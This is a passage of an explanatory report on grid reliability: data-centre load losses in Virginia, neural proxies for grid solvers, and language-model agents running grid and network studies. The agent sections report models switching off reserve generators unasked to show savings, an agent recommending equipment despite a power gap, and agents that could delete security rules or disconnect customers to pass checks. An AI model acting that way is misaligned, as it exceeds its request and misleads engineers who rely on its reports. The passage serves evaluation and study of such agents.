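
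### Data centres that disconnect during faults

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kV line there, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, investigated. Its report, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, found that all the lost demand came from data centres and that no utility equipment had disconnected it.

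Because many faults are temporary, utilities set their breakers to reconnect a line automatically after a short wait. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit, six in all within 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each one correctly in 42 to 66 milliseconds. During the faults, voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over during such a dip. Many battery systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres count dips, typically moving to backup power after three within a minute and staying there until someone reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

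A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when part of a conductor pulled loose from a 230-kV line owned by the utility Dominion Energy. PJM and Dominion presented preliminary findings two weeks later in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost (MW) | About 1,500 | About 3,800 |
| Peak frequency (normally 60 Hz) | 60.047 | 60.092 |
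| Load back on the grid | Most after hours | Within 30 minutes |

Dominion's own estimate for 2026 was 3,869 MW, although the two waves it counted, of 2,970 MW and 1,099 MW, add up to 200 MW more. PJM attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. When demand disappears, less power flows through the lines and voltage rises, as it does in the town when the load falls from 160 MW to 100 MW. Capacitor banks that were raising the voltage under heavy load then push it too high. Operators cut generation and switched equipment to lower the voltage, and PJM was back within its limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 the rules allow.

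Neither event caused a blackout, but both exposed a gap in planning. NERC says that planners had historically prepared the grid for large losses of generation, but not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale. In an ordinary N-1 calculation, the program removes the faulty line and leaves all the customers connected. Two independent programs could therefore do the calculation perfectly and agree that the grid was secure, while both missing the risk from lost demand.

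A stability study might not have done better. One that simulated a single fault and stopped after ten seconds would have missed the third dip in 2024, even with an accurate model of the data centres. Short-circuit studies may have a similar weakness. Dominion found that one data centre had fed current back into the 2026 fault, and a study that treated the site only as a consumer would miss that current.

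The written requirements also had a gap. NERC's planning standard lists failures after which a grid must not lose customers' load, except load lost in removing the faulty equipment. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) makes clear that load customers disconnect themselves doesn't count as a loss. A plan could therefore meet this requirement even if customers were about to disconnect 1,500 MW from the grid.

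### Rules for staying connected

Data-centre owners had good reasons for their settings. A brief switch to backup power disrupts them much less than a crash, and their equipment is often designed around the ITIC curve, an industry guide to the voltages that computers should tolerate. ESIG points out that this curve was never meant to keep large sites connected to the grid and does not match the depth and timing of grid disturbances. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres in the 2026 event "should not disconnect from the grid."

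*Ride-through* requirements oblige equipment to stay connected through a fault. Wind and solar farms once caused a similar problem, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. NERC's alert of May 2026 asked planners to add credible losses of data-centre load to their failure lists. Grid companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

FERC issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) on 16 July, six days before the larger event. It gave NERC until the end of the year to submit mandatory standards for what the industry calls computational loads, including data centres and cryptocurrency miners. NERC (2026) published drafts covering connection studies, modelling data, operating communications and the recording of disturbances. This first phase leaves out minimum voltage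 and frequency requirements, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

PJM's proposal goes further in its own region. In September, PJM wanted data centres to stay connected through any fault that the grid's protection clears normally (PJM, 2026). *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) put the voltage requirement into PJM's planning criteria, so engineers would check for it. The November filing covers sites of 50 MW or more and would take effect on 16 January 2027 (PJM, 2026). New sites would have to demonstrate compliance before connecting, and existing ones would generally have a year.

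PJM says these rules would have reduced the impact of the July event if data centres had followed them. That is plausible because the lost load caused the trouble, but the benefit depends heavily on how well PJM can verify compliance. The size threshold also matters. In May NERC was considering registering sites from 20 MW, but by October its draft standards applied only from 50 MW, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Twenty neighbouring sites of 40 MW each would be exempt, even though one fault could disconnect all 800 MW.

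### Testing models against recorded disturbances

To include this behaviour in a study, planners need a model of when each data centre will disconnect and reconnect. NERC's alert recommends collecting the settings of backup systems and protective devices, the shares of load from computing and cooling, and the voltage at which the site reconnects. It also recommends that line owners check the model against the site as built, where possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% while the computers are running.

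The best evidence that a model of a site is accurate comes from real faults. Control-room measurements taken every few seconds can miss a 42-millisecond voltage dip, so NERC wants fast recorders at data centres. Engineers feed the recorded voltage and frequency into their model of the site and compare its predicted power draw with the site's actual draw. If the two differ, the engineers look for the cause, correct the model and test it on another disturbance.

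Suppose a site was drawing 300 MW when the 2024 fault began, and dropped to zero at the third dip. A model that reconnects the load after every dip would be wrong by 300 MW. Engineers could fix it by adding a rule that the site disconnects after three dips in a minute. But a rule of three dips in 20 seconds would fit the recording just as well, because the third dip came after 16 seconds. If the next fault caused dips at 0, 15 and 40 seconds, only the one-minute rule would predict a disconnection. Engineers therefore need the actual settings as well as the recording. NERC learned of the counting scheme by talking to the owners.

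The 2026 event is a useful second test because a model fitted only to the 2024 dips might not include disconnection at high voltage, which PJM blames for the second wave. Dominion's timeline leaves some doubt about that cause, because the utility's last two attempts to reconnect the line came only 15 and 10 seconds before the wave. Recordings from the individual sites could show whether they reacted to high voltage or to further dips.

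Planners also test the model of the whole grid by simulating a past disturbance and comparing the result with the recorded voltages, flows and frequency. This can reveal errors that no test of a single site would show, such as a wrong response from distant power stations. In February 2026, FERC approved updated standards for validating generator and whole-system models, according to Texas RE, which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas.

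A validated model can go out of date when a site grows, changes its protection settings or switches from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. In its alert, NERC asks planners to do a new review after any of these changes. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computational load today and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. Sites that have not been built yet have no recordings to check a model against. Until they have been through a few faults, planners will have to rely on the owners' settings and commissioning tests, and also simulate some sites disconnecting even when those settings and tests indicate they would stay connected.

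## Bounding the errors of neural networks that replace grid solvers

Simulating more ways for data centres to disconnect adds to an already long list of calculations. MISO simulates about 10,000 possible failures every few minutes, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*. Planners have traditionally studied a few snapshots of the grid, but they may need to study thousands or millions as wind and solar power grow.

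Many of these cases involve *optimal power flow*, the problem of finding the cheapest generation schedule that respects the grid's limits. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard solver took 24 seconds on a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid at normal demand, and 83 seconds when demand was less than 10% higher. Even at 24 seconds each, a million cases would keep one computer busy for about nine months.

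A *neural proxy* is a neural network trained to imitate a solver's answers much faster than the solver can compute them. It can be wrong without warning, so engineers need to know how large its errors can get.

### Training a network to copy a solver

Developers usually start by running the solver on tens of thousands of demand patterns. The network takes the demand at each bus as its input and returns a setting for each generator. Training adjusts the network to reduce

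average of (network's answer − solver's answer)² + penalties for breaching limits

Developers then test it on cases they held back from training.

In the three-bus grid, suppose a cheap generator at bus 1 and an expensive one at bus 3 supply customers at bus 3. The direct line reaches its 250 MW limit when bus 1 sends 375 MW, so if demand is D MW, the expensive generator should produce max(0, D − 375) MW. Neural networks are well suited to computing this function because their most common building block, the *ReLU*, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

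Suppose training produces 0.8 × max(0, D − 375) instead, which uses the expensive generator too little. In a test of 1,000 cases, demand is below 375 MW in 990 and is 400 MW in the other 10. At 400 MW, bus 1 sends 380 MW and overloads the direct line by 3.3 MW. The average overload over the whole test is 0.03 MW. But if demand reaches 450 MW, bus 1 will send 390 MW and the overload will be 10 MW, three times the largest overload in the test.

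The *worst-case violation* is the largest breach of any grid limit over all inputs in a stated range. Here it is 10 MW for demand between 300 and 450 MW but zero for demand between 300 and 375 MW, so the figure means little without the range.

Real proxies can also have small average errors but much larger worst-case errors. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) tested a network that calculates power flow. On a 118-bus grid, its average power imbalance was below 1% of the average power at a bus, but its worst imbalances were often several times that average. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) cites research in which proxies came within 1% of the lowest cost on average but could exceed it by more than 100% in the worst case.

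More training data does not always reduce a neural network's error. Bhan and colleagues point out that the allowed schedules can form separate groups, while a neural network's output changes continuously with its input. Suppose a generator's best output jumps from 100 MW to 200 MW as demand passes some threshold. The network's output has to pass through the values in between, so close to the threshold its error will reach at least 50 MW, however many examples it was trained on.

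### Proving the worst case

Developers can deliberately search for inputs that cause large errors. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) describes a search for inputs that maximise the difference between a network's answer and the AC power flow. Such a search may find a large error, but ruling out a larger one requires a proof that covers every input in the range.

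An exact proof uses the fact that each ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. A solver can represent this with a variable b that is 0 or 1, as it does for candidate power lines. In the example, let z = D − 375 be the ReLU's input and h its output. For demand between 300 and 450 MW, z lies between −75 and 75, and the conditions are

h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z

h ≤ 75b and h ≤ z + 75(1 − b)

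The solver then maximises the overload on the direct line, which is ⅔(D − 0.8h) − 250. If b is 0, demand is at most 375 MW and there is no overload. If b is 1, the overload is largest when demand is 450 MW, at 10 MW. There are no other cases, so 10 MW is the proven maximum overload.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method for optimal power flow and applied it to grids of up to 300 buses. The proven worst-case errors were up to ten times larger than those that conventional testing found. As in the example, they occurred at the edge of the training range. Training on a wider range than the guarantee had to cover made them smaller.

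Each extra ReLU, like each extra candidate line, doubles the number of combinations. The AC equations make the problem much harder because they multiply voltages together. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, report that an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload on a 39-bus system had not finished after five hours.

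*Bound propagation* is faster. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries the limits through the network, layer by layer. In the example, h is never below zero, so the flow on the direct line can't exceed ⅔ × 450 = 300 MW, and the overload is at most 50 MW. But h is also never below z, and using that limit instead gives a bound of 10 MW, so the first bound is correct but five times too high.

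With one ReLU, software can pick the better line. In a network with hundreds, the limits calculated for each layer are usually somewhat loose, and the next layer's limits are calculated from them. Calculating power adds more looseness, because power is the product of voltage and current and the software has to bound that product too. The software can tighten the result by splitting the problem into cases, but it may run out of time before it finishes. A small bound is therefore good evidence that a network is safe within the stated range, but a large one may result from either a bad network or a loose calculation.

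### Putting the bound into training

Bound propagation uses simple formulas, so training can reduce the bound the same way it reduces the average error. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, did this for grids of 57 to 793 buses, with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. They trained matching networks without the bounds for comparison, then checked both sets with a slower verifier that computes tighter bounds, with a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds.

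They tried two designs. In the first, a network predicts generator settings and a power-flow solver calculates the rest. This is 40 to 140 times faster than full optimisation, but the verifier can't analyse the solver's iterations, so it can check only the generators' power and voltage. In the second, a network predicts the voltage at every bus and fixed formulas give the remaining quantities. This makes it at least 6,780 times faster than full optimisation, and the verifier can also check line flows and all bus voltages. The table gives the verified bounds for the second design, in per unit.

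| Grid | Voltage violation, ordinary training | Voltage violation, bounds in training | Generator power violation, ordinary training | Generator power violation, bounds in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 | 0.13 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.32 | 0.38 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 2.73 | 0.37 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 | 0.35 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The bound on line violations fell to zero for the 57-bus grid and by a factor of at least seven for the other grids. Giraud and colleagues put the overall reduction at one to two orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that a bound of 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use, since it would allow a voltage 35 percentage points beyond its limit. The remaining generator violations are easier to deal with, because an operator can cap a generator's setting but can't directly set the flow on a line.

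The fall from 53 to 0.35 probably overstates the improvement, because a voltage 53 times normal reflects a very loose bound rather than an error the network would actually make. In 5,000 test cases on the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation was 0.01 with ordinary training and 0.05 with the new method, and the worst generator violation hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.76. The method clearly produced networks whose errors are easier to bound, but it is less certain how far it reduced the true worst errors. For voltage on this grid, the new network's true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35.

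The second design had a small, mixed effect on cost accuracy, which fell from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus grid but rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the 793-bus grid. On the larger grid, though, the average match between supply and demand at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. The verified limits don't cover this mismatch, so a network could satisfy all of them and still leave a town short of power. Training also took 28 hours instead of 20.

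### Checking each schedule against a lower bound

An operator doesn't need a guarantee for every possible input if software can check each answer. Klamkin and colleagues train one network to produce a schedule and another to produce prices that establish a lower limit on the cost of any schedule, using the same duality argument as for a finished plan. The software accepts the schedule if its cost is close enough to that limit, and otherwise sends the case to a conventional solver.

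The comparison is valid only if the schedule and the prices each satisfy their own conditions, so the software first corrects both using fixed formulas. For example, if the proposed generation falls short of demand, the software raises every generator's output by the same share of its spare capacity.

Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the prices imply that no schedule can cost less than 100. A schedule that costs 100.5 is at most 0.5% above the cheapest, so the software accepts it. A schedule that costs 108 could be as much as 8% above the cheapest, so the software sends it to the solver. The solver may find that the true minimum is 107.5, in which case the schedule was within tolerance and the prices gave too low a bound. Running the solver unnecessarily takes some computing time but doesn't let a bad schedule through.

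Klamkin and colleagues ran 240,000 cases, equivalent to 10,000 scenarios for each hour of a day. They compared the method with a fast conventional solver sharing the work perfectly among 24 processors. With networks trained for a 1% tolerance, the combined method was faster by these factors:

| Grid | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | 2 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
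| 2,869 buses | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The gain depends on how rarely the software needs the solver. If the solver handles 1% of cases, and these are of average difficulty, the whole batch can't run more than 100 times faster. This is why the gain on the smallest grid almost disappears at a 0.5% tolerance. Networks trained without a target tolerance were 168 times faster there, but at a 1% tolerance they were slower than networks trained with one. The method also needs large batches, because a graphics processor gets its speed by working on many cases at once, so an operator who needs one schedule every five minutes would gain little.

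The guarantee applies to cost in a linear problem based on DC power flow, so it doesn't cover voltage. The problem also penalizes line overloads heavily instead of forbidding them, so an accepted schedule could contain a small overload if the penalty fits within the tolerance. The method extends to other convex problems, but the AC power flow equations are nonconvex.

### When the grid or the demand changes

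The guarantees from Giraud and colleagues hold for one grid and one range of demand. If a line goes out of service, the formulas that turn voltages into flows change, so engineers have to verify the neural network again. The guarantees also don't cover loads outside the range, such as one at 101% of its nominal value, but software can easily detect these and call a solver instead.

The self-certifying method should cope better, because it calculates a new bound for each case. Unfamiliar demand would probably lead to worse schedules or prices, so the software would send more cases to the solver. The same should happen after a change to the grid, if someone updates the grid data in the repair and bound formulas. If the data still include a line that is out of service, the bound will apply to a grid with that line in service rather than to the actual grid. Klamkin and colleagues varied only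 demand, so they did not test changes to the grid.

Neither method accounts for how the grid moves from one state to the next. If a generator can change its output by only 60 MW an hour, it can't follow a proxy's schedule of 100 MW at noon and 200 MW at one o'clock, even though each hour's schedule could pass on its own. Giraud and colleagues leave such limits to future work. A proxy also reproduces its solver's omissions. If the solver assumes that Virginia's data centres stay connected during a fault, so will the proxy.

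### Foundation models for power grids

Training a new proxy for every grid takes time and solved examples. In 2026 several groups released grid *foundation models*, networks trained on many grids so that engineers can apply them to other grids.

GridSFM trained on 54 grids of 500 to 4,000 buses. Its average cost error was 2.45% under new conditions on those grids. Bhan and colleagues do not claim that its schedules always respect every limit, and they suggest using them as starting points for a conventional solver, which still checks the physics. On an unfamiliar 10,000-bus grid, the solver failed in all 100 test cases when it started from GridSFM's answers. After GridSFM was *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on only 100 solved cases from that grid, the solver succeeded every time and typically needed less than a third of the usual steps. On a 6,470-bus grid, even the fine-tuned version saved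 almost nothing.

In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested GridSFM, GENCO and a third model, LUMINA, against the simple DC calculation. New lines increased errors more than outages did, which should concern planners in particular. Removing lines from a 118-bus grid raised the error of a fine-tuned GENCO by a factor of up to 5.5. Adding one line raised it by a factor of up to 20, though it stayed below the DC calculation's error. GENCO's training data included outages but no new lines. Even after fine-tuning on 250,000 solved cases, its error with an added line was more than ten times its error on the original grid.

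A model can estimate cost accurately and still fail in this way. After Jolotia and Pareek added a short, heavily loaded line to a 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM's cost error stayed at 1.1%. But the average amount by which nearby generators exceeded their limits on reactive power, which supports voltage, rose from 23% to 482% of their range.

LUMINA's inputs don't include the resistance or reactance of lines, so its answer can't change when a line gets longer. It was five times more accurate than DC optimal power flow on the original 118-bus grid, but 1.8 times less accurate after 12 lines were made six times as long.

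Heavy demand was also a problem. When demand reached the maximum the 118-bus grid could carry, the fine-tuned GENCO's errors were hundreds or thousands of times larger than at normal demand. GridSFM did much better up to its test grid's limit, but it still returned schedules above that limit, where no valid schedule exists. A solver would have failed to converge there, which at least warns an engineer that something may be wrong.

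Jolotia and Pareek found no reliable way to predict which new grids a model would work well on. On a grid whose size and structure fell within LUMINA's training range, its schedule errors were 17 times those of the DC version. All three models return a single answer with no estimate of its error, so a utility would have to run a solver to find out how far off the answer was.

### Use by utilities

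Puech and colleagues tested GENCO on measurements from Hydro-Québec's grid, which is more realistic than testing on artificial data but still not control-room use. The closest public example of practical use is a demonstration by Southern California Edison and the start-up ThinkLabs, announced in January 2026. VentureBeat reports that the software processed a year of hourly power flows for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. Latitude Media quotes ThinkLabs' head as saying the company trains "an AI surrogate model of the grid", so the software is a trained model rather than a faster solver. The reported figures measure speed, but the utility would also need to know the model's errors on its own circuits.

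Claims about speed also need checking. Puech and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for running the neural network on a graphics processor but the solver on a single processor core. They report that GENCO solves power flow up to 30 times faster than a conventional AC solver.

A cautious operator could use a proxy to screen thousands of possible failures and send the worrying ones to a solver. If the proxy wrongly passes a serious failure, the solver won't check it. The operator can estimate how often this happens by running the solver on a random sample of passed cases. If 3,000 such cases contain no overload, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 passed cases do. With 10,000 failures to screen every few minutes, that could still mean up to ten missed overloads each time.

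## Language-model agents that run grid and network studies

A language-model agent usually keeps the solver, whereas a neural proxy replaces it. The agent finds the right grid model, changes the inputs, starts the calculation and writes up the result. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tasks take up most of an expert's time, while the solver is fast. An agent can therefore save engineers a lot of effort without calculating anything. It can also make a study wrong, even when the calculation is correct, by giving the solver the wrong inputs or misreporting its output.

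### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer asks an agent whether bus 3 in the three-bus grid could receive 300 MW and still meet the N-1 criterion.

The language model first has to identify the grid, the demand and the test from the request, and fill in anything the engineer left out, such as whether to include planned but unbuilt lines. It then chooses from a list of tools, which are small programs with fixed inputs. Here it might call one tool to load the grid model, another to set the demand at bus 3, and a third to run a power flow with each line out of service in turn.

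With all lines in service, the solver finds no problem. But this grid's N-1 limit is 250 MW, so any single outage causes a 20% overload.

A checking program can then confirm that the solver converged, that generation matches demand, and that there were three outages for three lines. Finally, the language model writes the answer, and the checking program compares each number in it with the solver's output. If any check fails, the agent should report the failure and give no numbers. Rojas and colleagues call a system that follows these rules "solver-grounded".

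### Why the solver does the arithmetic

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, which does not ensure that its numbers obey the laws of physics. Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o a textbook problem about three electrical loads. It correctly calculated 900 watts of active power and 913.2 volt-amperes of apparent power, but gave the reactive power as 100 var. This is inconsistent with the first two figures, which imply a reactive power of √(913.2² − 900²) = 154.7 var.

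When GPT-5.5 calculated power flows without a solver, its average error per line grew from 3 MW on a 14-bus grid to 99 MW on a 118-bus grid. With a solver, the average error was about 0.0025 MW on both. In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) asked ten models 200 questions about power systems. The models answered 39% correctly overall, but only 22% of the questions about whether a grid stayed within its limits. Access to a solver and verified grid data improved the results considerably.

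There is little reason to rely on a model's arithmetic when a solver is available, even if newer models may be better at it. In another test by Rojas and colleagues, an agent used a solver to schedule electric-car charging. It matched the solver's own schedules on all 20 days but took about 30 seconds, while the solver alone took less than one. Unlike the solver alone, the agent could take a request in ordinary language. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) divides the work in the same way for distribution grids, the local networks that deliver power to homes.

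### Four agents for power studies

Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, describe a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory that solves optimal power flow problems and tests outages. With the system in She, Chen and colleagues (2026), *PFAgent*, a language model writes and runs simulation code over several requests, and has to carry earlier changes to the grid forward into later ones. (Rojas and colleagues also call one of their agents PFAgent, but it is a different system.)

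RTE, the French transmission operator, is exploring a system in which one agent plans a study and others carry out the steps. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) presents the system's first component, pypowsybl-mcp, which lets agents run a simulator that RTE's engineers already use. AgentiGrid, from the University of Sarajevo and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, connects an agent to simulation software written for supercomputers. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026), the agent changes a grid model, studies the result and tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

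| | GridMind | PFAgent | pypowsybl-mcp | AgentiGrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Optimal power flow, N-1 outages | Power flow with successive changes | Grid studies for a transmission operator | Repeated simulations towards a stated goal |
| Test grids | Standard grids of 14 to 300 buses | Four grids of 5 to 39 buses | Standard grids and full-size RTE grids | One synthetic 200-bus grid |
| Language models | Six, from OpenAI and Anthropic | An OpenAI model, with and without extra training | Not named | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
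| Reported success | 100% for optimal power flow on 118 buses | 100% of 100 scenarios in the best versions | Preliminary tests, no success rate | All 12 searches finished, some with wrong or incomplete answers |
| Deterministic checks | Convergence, power balance, grid limits | Code syntax and case loading, then an independent recalculation for scoring | The simulator's own calculations, with a script for auditors to rerun | Each command against the grid model, then grid limits |

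PFAgent's results depended heavily on the system built around its language model. The OpenAI model alone passed none of the 100 scenarios, and extra training on examples raised that to 58. When the software also gave the model relevant pages of the simulator's manual and a list of the grid's actual components, it passed all 100. However, PFAgent bypasses the language model for requests it recognises and fills in a prepared script instead, so the scripts may explain some of the improvement.

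She and colleagues then added 64 harder scenarios, and PFAgent passed 100 of the 164. They analysed the failures, wrote new rules for the agent and ran the same scenarios again, and it passed them all. The agent did improve on those tasks, but a fair test of the new rules would use scenarios that had played no part in writing them. In many of the original failures, the agent had used a valid command for taking a line out of service, but the scoring program accepted only a different one.

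All the published success rates come from small or artificial grids. AgentiGrid's test grid has 246 lines and transformers, far fewer than a regional operator such as MISO has to study. Rojas and colleagues set a harder task, in which an agent had to repair a grid with overloads, bad voltages or no power-flow solution. The share of cases it fully repaired fell from 62% on a 14-bus grid to 46% on 30 buses and 23% on 57 buses, partly because larger grids needed more steps than the agent's limit allowed.

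In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) calls the use of agents in power engineering "almost entirely experimental". Duke Energy's use of agents in interconnection studies is an exception, but AWS's public claim about it concerns the time saved, not how often the agents prepare the data wrongly.

### Errors a solver cannot prevent

Suppose the agent in the three-bus example loads a version of the grid with a planned second line between buses 1 and 3. That grid can deliver 375 MW under N-1, so the agent answers yes. The solver has converged, generation matches demand and every number in the report is traceable, but the planned line hasn't been built. She et al. say that confusing a built-in grid with a user's uploaded file is among the most common mistakes in code that language models write for these simulators.

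Labels cause similar trouble. In one example from Rojas and colleagues, an agent reports high voltage at buses 5, 6 and 7 of the standard 14-bus grid. The simulator counts from zero, so these are buses 6, 7 and 8 in the grid's published numbering. An engineer who looked for the problem at bus 5 would be checking the wrong bus.

An agent may also leave out a contingency. Konjicija and Peleš asked AgentiGrid to test single-line outages systematically and identify the most critical ones. All four models found the outage that raised costs the most, by 21.6%. But all four missed one outage after which no workable schedule existed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed a second. The agents chose which lines to test and stopped too early. Konjicija and Peleš expect that a broader sweep would have found the missing case. Testing all 246 lines and transformers in turn requires no judgment, so the agent's designers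 could provide that sweep as a single tool that runs a simple program.

In another AgentiGrid test, four models were asked to cut costs by adjusting each generator's output. No such adjustment could lower the cost, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly found. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead switched generators off and reported savings of 37% and 35%. Those generators had been running partly as reserve in case another failed. Konjicija and Peleš conclude that all four models performed the tasks well, but a planner who accepted the 37% saving would have given up reserve without asking to.

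GridMind's published log shows how a solver's output can be misreported. On the 118-bus grid, the agent reported 4,242 MW of demand but only 3,868 MW of generation, a gap of 374 MW. This is most likely a bookkeeping error that left out one generator, because Jin and colleagues list 54 for this grid and the log shows 53. GridMind is supposed to reject solutions whose power mismatch exceeds 0.0001 per unit, but this check did not stop the run. The agent warned about the gap, then simulated 186 outages and recommended new equipment to support the voltage anyway.

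The same report concluded that the grid had "robust thermal margins" because no outage caused an overload. In the outages it examined closely, the busiest equipment was at about 4% of its limit. Real grids are rarely that lightly loaded, so the limits in the file were probably placeholders and could not support a conclusion about margins. Jin and colleagues also report a maximum overload of 137% on this grid from five of the six models. The two results can't both be right if they used the same demand and limits.

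The sixth model, GPT-5 Mini, gave 165% and a different list of critical lines. Jin and colleagues attribute this to differences between language models and say the ranking has no reference answer. That is true of a ranking that weighs voltage against overloads by judgment. But the largest overload across a fixed list of outages is a single number that a short program can find in the solver's results.

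### Agents that change network configurations

Communications engineers can divide the work in the same way. The language model drafts new settings, and a configuration verifier replaces the solver and calculates where traffic would go.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to stop guests on an office's Wi-Fi from reaching the payroll server. The router reads its list of rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. At present the list has a single rule, which lets everything through. The agent could write any of these three changes:

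| Change | Guests reach payroll | Payroll staff reach payroll | Guests reach the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block guests, below the existing rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block the whole office, above the existing rule | No | No | Yes |
| Block guests, above the existing rule | No | Yes | Yes |

All three are valid settings, so a syntax checker would accept them. The first has no effect because the router never reaches the new rule. The second does what the engineer asked but also locks out the payroll staff. A test that checked only whether guests could reach the server would pass it.

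Repairs are riskier still, because the quickest way for an agent to restore a broken connection may be to delete the rule that blocks it, and that rule may be there for security. The connection would then work, and the engineer's request would look complete. To catch this, a tester has to compare all the connections the network allowed before the change with all those it allows afterward.

Changes that involve several routers are harder to judge, because a rule that is right for one router can be wrong in combination with another. *PowerBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that analyse power equipment. The agents did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so giving it more documents would not fix them.

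A laboratory test of such an agent starts from known settings and a complete list of requirements. In a production network, nobody may remember why a ten-year-old rule exists, so testers can't list everything that must stay the same. Testers can also reset laboratory routers after a mistake. Good laboratory results therefore support using an agent to draft changes, but they are weak evidence that it can safely apply them.

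### How to score an agent

A scoring program should check the grid model or settings that an agent produces and ignore its explanation of them. Trashchenkov's benchmark does this for 41 types of task by recalculating the relevant quantities and checking that they stay within limits. The agent runs in a sandbox that cannot reach the scoring program or the answers, and private random seeds generate fresh cases. The best agents scored close to the maximum, but the scores are weak evidence of how they would perform on a regional grid, because the tasks are compact and none of the scoring programs uses a full grid simulator.

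Scoring programs have bugs too. Trashchenkov checked the tasks that every agent failed, and in one case found an error in the scoring program.

The most dangerous mistake in a grid study is to call an unsafe case safe. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a *false-safe rate*, the share of dangerous cases that the agent failed to report with a supporting calculation. An agent that correctly guesses a dangerous case without simulating it gets no credit. The trial uses DC power flow on a 39-bus grid, where 46 lines and transformers give 1,035 possible pairs of failures. The agent may simulate up to 80 pairs and report up to 20, while a hidden program calculates all 1,035.

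In the trial, the worst 5% of pairs, 52 in all, count as dangerous. An agent can report only 20, so even a perfect one would leave out 32, for a false-safe rate of 62%. The rate can still be used to rank agents, but not to judge whether any is safe enough to use.

Unrequested changes need their own test. The scoring program can list every difference between the files before and after the agent's work, exclude those the request called for, and count the rest against the agent. In the AgentiGrid cost test, this would have exposed the generators that two models switched off, whereas a score based on cost alone would have ranked those models first. The repair test by Rojas and colleagues has a similar gap. It counts a repair as complete when no violations remain and allows the agent to cut customers' demand, so an agent could get full marks by disconnecting customers.

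Because language models can respond differently to the same request, one success is not enough. Rojas and colleagues recommend counting the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every one of k attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds every time with probability

pᵏ

An agent that is right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting ten attempts in a row right. Small samples can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Jin and colleagues timed each model over five runs on the 118-bus grid. If GridMind's 100% success rate comes from those runs, the true failure rate for a given model could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. AgentiGrid's results come from one search per model and task.

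Researchers running a benchmark can fairly repeat an attempt that failed because of a lost internet connection. Trashchenkov warns against repeating an attempt because it produced a bad answer, since the score would then reflect the best of several attempts.

Rojas and colleagues also measure how often an agent reports a failed check when one occurs. This rate should be read alongside the success rate, since an agent that refused every request would never hide a failure. How the agent discloses a failure also matters. GridMind disclosed its 374 MW gap, but a reader who skipped to the recommendations could have missed the warning. A stricter design would have withheld the recommendations until someone explained the gap.

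### Limits on access

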